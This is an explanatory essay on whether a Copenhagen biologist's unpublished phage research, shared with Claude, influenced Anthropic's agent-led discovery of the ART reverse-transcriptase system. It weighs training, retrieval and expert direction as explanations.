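# Whether Mario Rodríguez Mestre's unpublished data influenced Anthropic's ART enzyme finding

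## The ART finding and the question it raised

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, announced that Claude had found a previously undescribed enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The company named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), said that Claude had made the find "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Roughly 950 agents carried out the search. An agent is a running copy of a model that uses tools to work through an assigned task in many steps.

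Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished work with Claude during that time. He suspected that this work had influenced Anthropic's result, according to the newspaper's report, which The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic denied it, saying in a statement that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", which are stored records of people's conversations with the model. Bot Mutiny quoted the statement in *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

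There are three possible explanations for the overlap, and more than one may be partly true. Claude may have drawn on Mestre's material. The agents may have found the system independently. Or specialists may already have known enough about such systems, and Anthropic's own experts may have directed the search closely enough, that two groups were likely to find the same one. Judging between these explanations requires some biology and an understanding of how information gets into a model.

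### Enzymes, phages and repeats

A cell stores its genes as DNA. To use a gene, it copies the DNA into RNA, a similar but shorter-lived molecule, and usually then uses the RNA as instructions for building a protein. Some RNAs have other functions and are not used to make protein. Biologists call these RNAs, and the DNA they are copied from, non-coding. A reverse transcriptase (RT) is an enzyme that does the reverse, copying RNA into DNA. HIV, for example, uses one to copy its RNA genes into DNA, which it then inserts into the DNA of human cells.

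Bacteria have RTs too, and often use them to fight viruses, as Constantin notes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). According to GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, the better-known bacterial defences destroy the invader's DNA, whereas RT defences build DNA, and for years biologists had little idea why that helped. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase*, a pre-print (a paper posted before peer review), is about one case they have begun to work out, a defence called DRT10. In DRT10 the RT works with a non-coding RNA and makes the same stretch of DNA over and over. So biologists already knew of RTs that work with a non-coding RNA, which is one reason to look closely at a new example.

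Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage gets its DNA into a bacterium, which makes new phages, usually until it bursts. Most phages have tens of thousands of nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. A jumbo phage, by the usual convention, has more than 200,000, and nobody knows what many of its genes do. Very large phages sometimes carry molecular systems that one would expect only in bacteria. Endpoints News reported in *A Jennifer Doudna-led team finds a new CRISPR enzyme* that a team led by Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing, found a CRISPR enzyme in such phages.

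A repeat array is a stretch of DNA in which similar units recur at regular spacing. The best-known example is CRISPR, in which the repeats alternate with snippets that the bacterium has saved from viruses it encountered earlier. The cell copies the array into RNA and cuts it into pieces that each carry one snippet. If the same virus returns, the matching piece recognises the virus's genetic code and triggers a Cas enzyme, which often cuts the virus apart (Rockefeller University, *Researchers find CRISPR is capable of even more than we thought*). Gene editing uses the same machinery, with a scientist supplying the guide RNA to choose where the enzyme cuts.

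### What ART is, and what Anthropic tested

ART consists of an RT, a neighboring partner gene of unknown function, and an array of short, evenly spaced non-coding repeats. Constantin reports 3 to 21 repeats per array. The system occurs mainly in phages.

Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies of a jumbo phage had identified the RT, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). The company's narrower claim of novelty is that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise that the enzyme, the array and the partner gene form one system. If something of Mestre's did help Claude, the useful part was probably about the enzyme's surroundings (the repeats, the partner gene, or just a hint that the region was worth examining), because the enzyme was already in the literature.

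ART resembles CRISPR in its layout. In both, a long, evenly spaced array sits near the gene for an enzyme that handles DNA, and the array gives rise to a set of small RNAs. But ART arrays lack the *cas* genes found near CRISPR arrays, and nobody has shown that the RNAs from an ART array guide an enzyme to anything. Anthropic argues that ART is worth taking seriously because only a handful of known systems share this set of features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a decent reason to run experiments, though it is weak evidence about what they will find.

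Claude's part was limited to computation and hypotheses, so Anthropic's scientists ran some laboratory experiments, which showed that the array produces distinct short RNAs. Published data from a phage of *Staphylococcus*, a common bacterium, show the same RNAs during infection. According to Constantin, they made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. That is a large share for DNA that codes for no protein, so the array probably isn't junk.

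Anthropic has not shown that the RT makes any DNA or that it works on the RNAs from the array. The company also doesn't know what ART does for the phage. Nobody has edited a gene with it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear. Feng Zhang of MIT, one of the pioneers of CRISPR editing, reviewed the company's preprint and called the link between RTs and repeat arrays "genuinely intriguing".

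These gaps do not matter much to the dispute over Mestre's data. Both sides say they noticed an arrangement of genes and repeats, which a person or a model can identify in a DNA sequence without evidence of whether the enzyme works.

### Training, context and retrieval

Suppose a doctoral student pastes a chapter of her unpublished dissertation into a chat with a language model and asks it to tidy the English. The chapter contains one valuable observation, that a certain gene in a certain phage always has a run of repeats beside it. A year later, a stranger asks the same company's model to look for anything odd in phage DNA. Could her chapter help him?

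While the student is chatting, the chapter is in the model's *context*, the text and files that the model can read during one session. The model can use anything in the chapter, and might suggest that she check related phages for the same repeats. But reading the chapter does not change the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine how it responds, so the stranger's session starts without the chapter. Memory features don't change this, because they store text from a user's chats and add it only to that same user's later context. Somebody would have to pass the observation on. For example, an employee who had read the chapter could write a hint into the stranger's instructions, which would make it part of his session's context.

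*Training* is the process that sets the weights. The company runs text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Later stages of training reward it for good answers. The student's chapter enters this process only if the company keeps her transcript and includes it in the data for a later model before that model's training cut-off (the date after which no new data go in). Even then, one chapter among trillions of words can easily leave no usable trace. It may also leave the new model able to reproduce a sentence of it, or just slightly more likely to look for repeats beside that gene, without being able to report why. The last possibility is awkward because the stranger might take the result for the model's own good idea. If the student deleted her chat after training, the weights would stay as they were.

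*Retrieval* means fetching outside material into the context while the model works. A model with the right tools can search the web, open files or query a database. If the student's university has put her dissertation online, the stranger's model can find it there even if she never pasted it into a chat. If the chapter is only in her Google Drive, a model can reach it through a connector, which lets the model read a user's other services, but her connector works only in her sessions. The stranger's model could also fetch the chapter from the company's own store of transcripts, but only if somebody at the company gave it a tool to search them. Retrieval normally leaves a record, because the software can log each search or file request, and an investigator with the complete log could look for it. The session's log would not show what went into the model's weights months earlier.

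These differences are easy to miss because the name Claude covers a series of models. Mestre's team used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, while the agents that found ART ran on Claude Mythos 5. Information does not pass from one model to another just because they share a name. If Mestre's material reached the agents, it came through the training data, a tool that fetched it, or a person who gave it to them.

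Mestre has said he is concerned that his unpublished data influenced the finding through model training. Anthropic denied this and added that its molecular biology team has no access to user transcripts, which is relevant to whether a person could have passed on his data.

### The exact question

Did material that Mestre gave Claude causally contribute to the ART finding?

"Material" here includes anything Rodríguez Mestre or his colleagues typed into a conversation or attached as a file, and anything Claude read through a connector on their behalf. How much Anthropic's denial rules out depends partly on whether all of this counts as a "user transcript". "Causally contribute" means that the agents would have been less likely to notice ART, or less likely to treat it as worth reporting, if the team had never given Claude the material. The material need not have been the only or main cause,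 and nobody at Anthropic need have intended its influence or known about it.

The answer is yes only if Mestre's unpublished material reached the agents and affected the finding. Suppose one of his transcripts did get into the training data, but the agents would have spotted the repeats in the raw DNA anyway. Anthropic would then have to retract its statement about transcripts, but the answer would still be no.

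People have also argued about who saw the system first. Mestre's team reportedly came across the enzymes in 2022, and Anthropic formed its biology group in the spring of 2026. If his account is right, his team was years ahead, whether or not Claude learned anything from it. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier *published* work describing ART. Both claims can be true, since Mestre's team had not published.

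*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting in MIT Technology Review, paraphrases a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. By that standard, nobody has yet discovered much about ART, but the question of where the agents got the idea remains.

The main public events, all in 2026, are these:

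- 23 September: Anthropic announces the ART finding.
- 27 September: The New York Times reports Mestre's suggestion that his team's work may have helped Claude.
- 8 October: CNN publishes Hunt's *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why* (2026).
- 11 October (the reported date): a pre-print on the system appears on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers that have not yet gone through peer review.
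- 16 October: Anadolu Agency, the Turkish state news agency, publishes an interview with Mestre, which also runs as Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026).

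## Mestre's case that Claude drew on his work

### The jumbotron work

Mestre says he and his colleagues first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022 and have studied them since. They call the system "jumbotrons". He says they also knew about the repeats more than a year before Anthropic announced ART. They had published nothing on the system by then.

The repeats matter more to Mestre's case than the enzymes do, because the RT was already in the literature. He therefore had useful unpublished knowledge only once his team noticed the repeats. He says this was by September 2025 but has not given a more exact date.

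Press coverage tends to conflate when the team found the enzyme with when it recognised the whole arrangement. Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, published by the Spanish news site elDiario.es, reports Mestre's claim that he described the system in 2022. In biology "described" usually means "published", but it can't mean that here because the data were unpublished. *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), in the Argentine newspaper Perfil, reports that researchers say they have studied these same structures since 2022. Perhaps the team did see the whole arrangement that early. But if they had found only the enzyme in 2022, their head start on the arrangement, which matters most here, was shorter than four years.

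### What he gave Claude

Mestre told The New York Times that he had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years and had given them important findings about the enzyme, according to a summary of the interview in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The material reportedly included code, manuscript and dissertation drafts, and analyses he ran on a private account. In an October interview with the agency, published by Sabah, he said it also included conversations about unpublished work. He added that connectors had given Claude access to parts of his research environment, including Slack messages and the Google Drive that held his team's projects.

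Some of this material would reveal far more than the rest. A draft manuscript about jumbotrons would probably state the whole finding in plain prose, which is about the easiest form for a language model to use. Code is harder to judge, because a script that looks for repeats close to an RT gene would reveal the idea but one that fixes the colours on a graph would not. Mestre's claim about the connectors is about access. A model with access to a folder does not necessarily open every file in it, and he has not said which files Claude read.

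He has also not made public what type of plan he had, how he had set his privacy options, or when the relevant chats took place. The plan and the setting bear on what Anthropic's rules allowed it to do with his data. (A "private account" sounds more like a personal subscription than a university contract, but that is a guess.)

Only part of those three years can support his case. Before his team noticed the repeats, he had nothing to tell Claude that would have pointed to ART as a system. Nothing he typed after the training cut-off of Claude Mythos 5, the model the agents ran on, could have changed its weights. If his work reached the model through training, it did so through chats between those two dates. The public does not know whether he had any chats in that period or whether he discussed the repeats in them.

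### How his claim changed

Mestre voiced his strongest suspicions in late September. He told the Times that the system was already known, and that the real issue was whether Claude had reached it by its own reasoning or had been partly steered by his team's work. He worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models, and he thought it important to raise the possibility. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), the Media Monitor summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes a slightly different suspicion, in which he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Taken literally, that means employees reading his chats rather than a model training on them, but it may be a loose paraphrase, since the summary is two steps removed from anything he said.

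Anthropic denied both, but Mestre said he would stop using Claude and recommended that others look for alternatives. Martínez Ron quotes that recommendation in the headline. Mestre's decision is little evidence that Claude used his work. A scientist with years of unpublished results has a lot to lose from a leak and can switch to another company's model fairly easily, so even a small risk could justify leaving.

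By 8 October he had partly retreated from this position. He reportedly told CNN that he was not alleging that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and that he could not show that Claude had used it. He found it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction explained the result than that Claude had used his data.

In the Anadolu interview, published eight days later, he again said his team's work might have steered Claude and that the finding overlapped very closely with theirs. He also said he could not be certain. This is compatible with what he reportedly told CNN, since he could have considered that influence possible but thought another explanation more likely. Anadolu published his answers in Turkish, so small differences in wording between the interviews don't deserve much weight.

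Mestre was firmer that the result should not be called a fully autonomous discovery. He told Anadolu he would call it AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached it without any help from his work. That objection does not depend on what happened to his data, though the press has often reported the two issues together.

Mestre accused nobody of theft in the interview, but the headlines went further. Sabah's headline uses the phrase "stolen scientific discovery", and its introduction says Mestre implied that Claude had copied his research. The headline of Martínez Ron's article describes a biologist who suspects that AI has stolen his ideas.

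### The argument in four premises

Mestre has given interviews and has not set out a formal argument. To get from what he says to the conclusion that his material helped Claude find ART, one would need something like this:

1. ART and jumbotrons are the same system.
2. Mestre's team gave Claude the information about jumbotrons that would help someone find ART.
3. That information had a way to get from the team's accounts to Anthropic's agents.
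4. The overlap would be hard to explain if the information had not reached them.

The first three premises establish only that Claude could have used his work. The fourth has to turn "could have" into "probably did".

### Are ART and jumbotrons the same system?

Mestre told Anadolu that the two groups had found the same genes in the same viruses, not just studied similar protein families. This is a much stronger claim, because a protein family can have many members that do different jobs in different organisms, so two laboratories can work on one family for years without studying the same system. If the genes and the viruses are the same, both groups were looking at the same stretches of DNA.

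It still falls a little short of what the argument requires. Two biologists can study the same stretch of DNA, and only one may notice the repeats or connect them to the enzyme. Mestre says his team knew about the repeats, and he speaks of "genes" in the plural, which may well include the partner gene. It is less clear whether the team had identified the enzyme, the partner gene and the array as one system before Anthropic did.

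Outsiders can't check much of this yet. Anthropic's announcement and preprint describe ART's genes, its array and the short RNAs that the array produces. For jumbotrons, outsiders have only a nickname, the kind of virus and Mestre's own statements. The public details are consistent with his claim, since earlier researchers found ART's enzyme in a jumbo phage and Mestre says jumbotrons occur in jumbo phages. But ART and jumbotrons could still be different systems in the same group of viruses.

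The match could also be partial. If ART turns out to be more widespread than jumbotrons, jumbotrons may be one branch of a larger family. That would hardly weaken Mestre's case, because knowing about one example, with its repeats, could be enough to prompt a person or a model to look for others.

He is probably right that the systems are the same, though for now the evidence is almost entirely his word. He is a specialist, and nobody outside his team can compare his data with Anthropic's published description. He also has a reason to be careful, because other biologists will check the claim as soon as he publishes. Anthropic has answered that it knew of no published work describing ART, which does not dispute the match. The main reason for caution is hindsight, since somebody who reads a description of ART and then goes back to old notes about odd repeats near an RT may see a closer resemblance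 than anyone saw when writing them.

Publication would help Mestre's case a great deal, but as of 16 October Sabah still described him as not having shared his findings publicly, which would rule out a dataset or thesis as well as a paper. If the preprint that reportedly appeared on bioRxiv on 11 October came from his team, it is hard to reconcile with that description, unless Anadolu spoke to him before that date or missed the preprint.

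A paper published now could show that jumbotrons and ART are the same, but outsiders would also need dated drafts, analyses or messages to establish what the team knew before 23 September. Such records should exist, because the team kept its projects on Google Drive and discussed work on Slack, and both services record dates.

### Did Claude receive the useful part?

This also rests on Mestre's word, but it is an ordinary claim. Many scientists use language models to write code and tidy drafts, and Anthropic has not disputed that Mestre did. The company's statement concerns what happened to user transcripts afterwards.

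It is unclear which part of Mestre's knowledge Claude received. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he spoke of important findings about the enzyme, which may or may not have included the repeats. A draft that described the repeats beside the RT would have given Claude nearly everything that Anthropic later presented as new, while one that discussed the RT without the repeats would have added little to what Claude could have learned from published papers. Mestre could clear this up without Anthropic's help by releasing one dated chat that mentions the repeats. He may well be reluctant to reveal unpublished research for the sake of this argument, and a screenshot would not satisfy everyone, but others could then examine his claim instead of relying on his word.

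### From his account to the agents

No public evidence supports the claim that Claude drew on Mestre's work. Mestre worries that Claude learned of it through training, but Anthropic denies that Claude trained on any user transcripts. He has not identified a file, a log or an employee that connects his account to Anthropic's enzyme search.

Connectors to Google Drive and Slack, which Mestre mentioned, make it more likely that something valuable ended up in one of his own sessions, perhaps without his pasting it there. They do not explain how anything would then get from his account to a group of agents working for Anthropic, so his remarks about them can make the route sound better established than it is.

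Anthropic's announcement describes its life sciences group as a single team that works on everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. The group that reported ART therefore also helps decide how Claude learns biology. If the training materials had included user chats, little transfer between departments would have been needed. But the description only concerns how Anthropic organises its staff, and it gives no reason to think that the materials included anyone's chats. At most, it makes it reasonable to ask what that biology training contained.

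### How surprising is the overlap?

Suppose that the first two premises are true and that a route of some kind existed. How much should the overlap itself raise one's suspicion? Probability theory has a standard way to put this:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the overlap if Claude used his work ÷ chance of the overlap if it did not)

The "odds" are the odds that Claude used Mestre's work, before and after taking the overlap into account. The top of the fraction cannot exceed 1, so the bottom limits how strong the evidence can be. For illustration, if the agents had an even chance of finding and reporting ART without Mestre's material, the overlap can at most double the odds. If they had a one in a hundred chance, it can multiply the odds by up to a hundred. Mestre has not estimated this chance, and the premise has no support until somebody does.

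There is some reason to think the agents' chance of finding the system was not tiny. According to Perfil, they went through more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours, with instructions to look for new and interesting RTs. Mestre's team had noticed the same system by studying the same kind of enzyme, so it could evidently be found that way. This is far from showing that the agents were likely to find it, let alone to pick it out as worth reporting.

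Mestre came forward because Claude's finding resembled his work. Many biologists use Claude, and if a different team had had the same unpublished result, that team might have come forward instead with a similar case. The bottom of the fraction should therefore include the chance that any Claude user had already found what the agents found. That chance is bound to be higher than the chance for one researcher named beforehand, which makes the coincidence less striking than it must have felt to Mestre in Copenhagen.

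Mestre's own criticism of Anthropic weakens this premise further. He told Anadolu that he objects to the word "autonomous" because the company had given Claude a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had already prepared. If he is right, the experts had done part of the work of finding ART before the agents started, so Claude had less need for his work.

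## Anthropic's case that Claude found ART independently

Anthropic describes a smaller role for its experts than Mestre does. Its announcement said that their "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The company's case for independent discovery therefore depends on what the agents did between those two steps. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report that Anthropic calls its preprint, describes that part in more detail. All six authors, including Yoon and Athukoralage, work for the company.

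### How the agents searched

Biologists who want to find new molecular systems in a very large database usually write a program that looks for relatives of a known system and sorts the results by features chosen in advance. Yoon and colleagues point out that such a program will miss any oddity that nobody thought to include. An expert reading the DNA might catch it, but the databases hold billions of sequences and double in size about every four years. Yoon's team wanted to find out whether language models could do some of the expert's reading as well as the sorting, and chose RTs as a test case.

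If they are right about such programs, that helps explain how biologists could have known of the RT without anyone publishing a description of the array beside it. Someone who reads the DNA next to the enzyme has a fair chance of finding repeats that a survey would miss if it didn't check for them. Mestre says his team found them, and a second group that read the same DNA could well have found them too.

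The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5 and worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting Claude write and run programs. They searched 1.9 billion protein clusters, which are groups of proteins with similar sequences. Databases this large rely heavily on metagenomics, in which researchers read all the DNA in a sample, such as soil or seawater, without first growing the organisms in it. Much of this DNA comes from microbes and viruses that nobody has studied individually.

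According to Constantin, the scientists gave Claude a single research brief, which was to find new RT systems in this database. For each task, one agent made a plan and carried it out while a second agent reviewed the work. Agents could also open new tasks as they went. The search went roughly like this:

1. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of RTs, or one in every 9,500 clusters in the database.
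2. They scored 3,564 families of genes that might be partners of those RTs.
3. They wrote 19 reports and submitted them for human review.

News stories based on the announcement give slightly different figures. Anadolu Agency, for example, reported that the agents narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20. Most of the difference is rounding, but "systems" could wrongly suggest that Claude found thousands of new molecular machines. The agents had a long list of genes that might work with an RT, and most may be unrelated to one.

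The search took 21.5 hours and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. (The announcement gives about 21 hours, 950 agents and 210 million tokens.) Each session averaged about 227,000 tokens, roughly as much text as two novels. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that Anthropic said this kind of search, if it scales up, could reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. If experts could do the work in a few months, the task was laborious but not exceptionally hard, which makes it more believable that the agents managed it unaided.

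The overlap with Mestre's work is also less surprising because the search produced 19 reports rather than one. Each report was a chance to match something a biologist had noticed but not yet published.

### What the agents had to start with

Apart from the database, the main input Anthropic has described is the brief. Press accounts paraphrase it in about a line, and the exact wording matters because even a short brief can contain a strong hint. If the scientists told the agents to look for repeats near RTs, they supplied the most useful idea themselves. The finding would then be less impressive as autonomous work, but the agents would also have had less need for Mestre's work. If the scientists asked only for new RT systems, the idea of looking at repeats came from the model or from something the agents read while working.

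Even a request only for new "systems" would have led the agents to examine the DNA around each enzyme. Yoon and colleagues note that RTs in bacteria often work with a partner protein and non-coding RNAs, and that the genes for all of these are close together. Any model trained on the published literature on bacterial RTs would have this information. The agents therefore needed no information from Mestre to examine the neighboring DNA, although this does not explain why one of them focused on repeats.

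The other important input is what Mythos 5 learned in training. A training cut-off before the team's first chats about the repeats would rule those chats out as a source, but Anthropic's reply to Mestre gave no date. The cut-off must be earlier than the search, which took place between the spring of 2026, when the company formed the research group, and the announcement on 23 September. Mestre says his team knew about the repeats by September 2025. The public dates therefore leave several months in which he could have told Claude about them in time for the information to enter the training data.

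A single cut-off date might not settle the question either. AI companies usually give the cut-off for the text a model learns from first, and the data used in later stages of training can be newer. Anthropic would have to give the cut-off for every stage.

### The repeats an agent saw "by eye"

ART came from what Constantin calls a side path, not directly from the sorting and scoring. An agent opened the raw DNA next to an unusual RT and noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye". It noticed the pattern before counting the copies, checking whether they matched any known system or looking for earlier papers. It submitted its report after those steps.

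An agent reads DNA as a string of letters. Yoon and colleagues describe the array as made of units about 200 letters long, so the 3 to 21 repeats that Constantin reports would span roughly 600 to 4,000 letters. A person scrolling through that much sequence could easily miss a pattern that recurs only every 200 letters. Language models are well suited to spotting it because they learn by predicting what comes next, and repeated text is easy to predict after the first copy.

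Anthropic also examined the inside of Mythos 5 and attributes the agent's behaviour to particular internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. If that is right, the agent noticed the repeats through a general ability that would work on any repeated sequence, and it did not need to remember anything about jumbotrons.

The record of the agent's session is Anthropic's best evidence. If the agent had been given the answer, the record would probably show it. A draft of Mestre's manuscript would appear as a file the agent had opened, and a tip from an employee would appear in its instructions. If the agent had read about the repeats in a paper or on a website, the search would come before its remark about seeing them, but in Constantin's account the literature search came afterwards. A reader can follow the agent from the raw sequence to its report without finding a step that only an outside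 hint would explain.

The agents set tasks for one another, so a hint could have entered in one session and reached another as an ordinary instruction. Anyone checking the record would therefore need to read the earlier sessions that led to this one, including the original brief. They would also need the complete logs, because the paper describes only selected passages.

The log is much weaker evidence about training. Suppose Mestre's draft had been in the training data and had made Mythos 5 slightly more likely to look for repeats beside the RTs of jumbo phages. The agent would have opened the same DNA, remarked on the same pattern and carried out the same checks. The log would look much the same either way, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the model had learned from Mestre. It would be stronger evidence if the agent had used the word "jumbotron" or repeated a phrase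 from his draft, but nobody has reported that it did.

The finding about internal signals has a similar limit, because it explains only how the agent could detect the repeats, which was probably the easier part. Genomes contain many repeats, most of no interest to anyone looking for new enzymes. The agent also had to choose that stretch of DNA to read and decide that the pattern was worth reporting. Public knowledge could account for both decisions. The RT was unusual, which is a reason to read the DNA around it, and any model trained on some biology would have learned that the discovery of CRISPR also began with someone noticing odd repeats. Mestre's material is therefore not needed to explain the agent's discovery, but it could still have had an influence.

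### When the scientists took over

Yoon and colleagues divide the work into two phases. In the first, the agents ran the search "without human intervention" and gave written reports to human reviewers. In the second, according to the passage Bot Mutiny quotes, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

Directing the analysis does not fit comfortably with the announcement, in which the scientists' only contributions were writing the initial prompt and doing lab work. The announcement may have been referring only to the events that led up to the agent's report. Dario Amodei wrote more cautiously that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

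The first phase matters far more to Mestre's question, because that is when the agent noticed the repeats. Someone who knew about his work could have influenced that phase only beforehand, by putting a hint in the brief or in other material given to the agents. Afterwards, they could have recognised ART among the 19 reports and pushed the team to pursue it, or steered the later analysis. That might help explain why Anthropic announced this system and not another, but it could not explain how the agent noticed the repeats.

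Someone at Anthropic had to choose which of the reports to test in the laboratory. Anthropic counts ART among the top candidates, and a repeat array beside an RT would interest most biologists who work on such enzymes, so the choice needs no special explanation. If several of the other 18 reports described equally strange systems that nobody claims to have told Claude about, it would be easier to believe that the agents found ART unaided.

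### Anthropic's reply to Mestre

Anthropic answered Mestre in a short statement containing three claims, which concern published work, training and its biologists' access to transcripts.

Anthropic said it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". This mainly addresses credit, by denying that the company knowingly presented a published finding as new. Mestre could accept the statement as true because his work was unpublished. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes it as doctoral work. The statement would also be true if Anthropic knew of papers about parts of the system or about something similar. Earlier studies had identified the RT, for example, and Amodei acknowledged that a team at Stanford had found a system similar in some ways.

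Anthropic's claim about the literature is also a claim about what its staff knew. A model can learn something in training that no employee has read, so the staff could be sincere and still not know whether Mestre's drafts had affected Claude.

The company's second claim, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", is the most important, because it denies the route that worries Mestre. If it is true in its ordinary sense, his chats did not shape the weights of Mythos 5. (Whether Anthropic's rules would have allowed such training is a separate question.) But the wording is loose in a few places where precision would help:

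- **The model.** In a reply about ART, "Claude" presumably means Mythos 5. AI companies often use one model to write or grade training examples for another, however, so a model that had learned from transcripts could in principle pass something on to one that had not. It is hard to see a single team's observation about phage repeats surviving that process.
- **The stage of training.** "Trained" ought to cover everything that changes the weights, including the later stages in which a company trains a model on sample conversations and rewards good answers. People sometimes use the word only for the first and largest stage.
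- **The material.** A "transcript" might include attached files and connector content, or only the conversation itself. If it means only the conversation, a draft manuscript attached to a chat could fall outside the denial, and that is exactly the kind of document that would have helped most.

Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by stating that no content from any user's account, including files and connector data, entered any stage of training for Mythos 5 or the models that helped train it.

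There is no sign that Anthropic chose its words to exploit these gaps. Press statements are short, and this one probably means what an ordinary reader would take it to mean. Anthropic also knows what it trained its models on, whereas Mestre can only guess. A flat denial would be risky if it were false, because many employees work on training data and could contradict it, and a court might one day order the company to produce its records. The denial therefore deserves considerable weight, probably more than anything Mestre has said publicly about training. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in denying his suggestion, and as of 3 October, Bot Mutiny had found nothing in the coverage that would settle the matter.

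Finally, Anthropic claimed that its molecular biology team has no access to user transcripts. This addresses a different suspicion, which *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* attributes to Mestre, that the team might have learned from his conversations. If the claim is true, nobody on the team could have opened his chats, noticed the repeats and written a hint into the brief. The team also probably could not have given its agents access to transcripts that it could not reach itself.

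The claim does not cover other employees. A company that runs a chat service normally has some staff who can read conversations under certain conditions, such as when investigating abuse, and one of them could have passed something on. Nobody has offered any evidence that this happened. An employee would have had to come across Mestre's chats, understand why an obscure arrangement of phage genes was valuable, and tell the biologists about it, presumably in breach of company rules.

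The claim about access may also support the one about training, because the group that reported ART also helps train Claude in biology. This group is probably the "molecular biology team" in the statement, though Anthropic has not said so explicitly. If it is, the people who taught Claude biology could not read user transcripts, and so could not have selected Mestre's for training. Colleagues elsewhere in the company could still have supplied training data that contained his transcripts.

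None of the three claims covers material the agents might have fetched from outside Anthropic's transcripts while they worked. Mestre's complaint was about his use of Claude, so the company had no particular reason to mention such material.

CNN reportedly asked Anthropic to comment for its 8 October story and got no reply. The lack of a reply is weak evidence, because companies often decline to repeat an answer they have already given. But by then Mestre had explained his suspicions in more detail, and the company could have given a training cut-off or said whether "transcripts" included files.

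Anthropic also edited its announcement twice in October. By 7 October it had corrected "hotspring" to "hot spring" in the opening passage. By 28 October it had moved the announcement to the research part of its website and divided it into chapters. Neither edit changed the introduction's wording about the scientists' "high-level direction".

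## The case that public knowledge and expert direction explain the overlap

By October Mestre himself leaned towards explaining the overlap by public knowledge and expert direction, rather than by his data or a very independent Claude. DNA databases are public, and so are most papers on bacterial RTs. Two groups that have read the same papers and search the same databases for the same kind of enzyme will tend to find the same systems. If one of those groups also has experts who know where the interesting DNA usually lies, the overlap may need no further explanation.

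### Searching by neighbours

In bacteria and phages, genes that work together often sit side by side. The cell can then switch them on together, and they are more likely to stay together when DNA moves from one microbe to another. Biologists use this to guess what an unknown gene does, roughly as follows:

1. Choose a "bait" gene and search the databases for its relatives.
2. Pull out the DNA on both sides of each relative.
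3. Sort the neighbouring genes into families and count how often each family appears beside the bait.
4. Compare that count with how often the family appears beside genes picked at random.

Suppose a family appears beside 40% of the RTs in some group but beside only 0.1% of random genes. It is 400 times more common there than chance would predict, so it very likely has something to do with the RT. (Biologists have to count near-identical phages only once, since close relatives share neighbours whether or not the genes cooperate.)

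The method is routine. In *Small serine recombinases are markers for antiphage defense system discovery*, Duerkop (2026) searched near the gene for a small DNA-rearranging enzyme in many groups of bacteria and found both known and previously unknown defences against phages.

Mestre has published two surveys of this type on bacterial RTs, both in Nucleic Acids Research. In 2020 he and his colleagues examined retrons, in which an RT works with a non-coding RNA. They found that retrons generally have a third part, either a separate protein or an extra piece fused to the RT, and used it to sort retrons into 13 types. Their 2022 survey covered a more varied family of RTs called UG/Abi. They expanded the family to 42 groups, predicted that most groups work with other genes, and reported one of these systems in viruses that infect human gut bacteria.

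Anyone who had read those two papers would know to look for a partner gene and a non-coding RNA beside an unfamiliar RT, and would not be surprised to find such a system in a phage. The journal is free to read, so a model trained on scientific literature has very likely seen both papers. Mestre's published work may therefore have helped Claude find ART, as it would have helped a graduate student. That would not settle whether his private material also had an influence, but it does make the question harder to investigate, because any resemblance between the agents' reasoning and Mestre's could have come from papers he chose to publish.

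### Why the repeats would stand out

Phages leave little DNA between their genes. An ART array can run to about 4,000 letters that code for no protein, so a person who looked at the DNA would probably notice such a long gap and wonder what it was for.

Most biologists would then think of CRISPR. The agent that found ART seems to have reacted much as a specialist would. According to Recul, it called the DNA beside the gene "spectacular".

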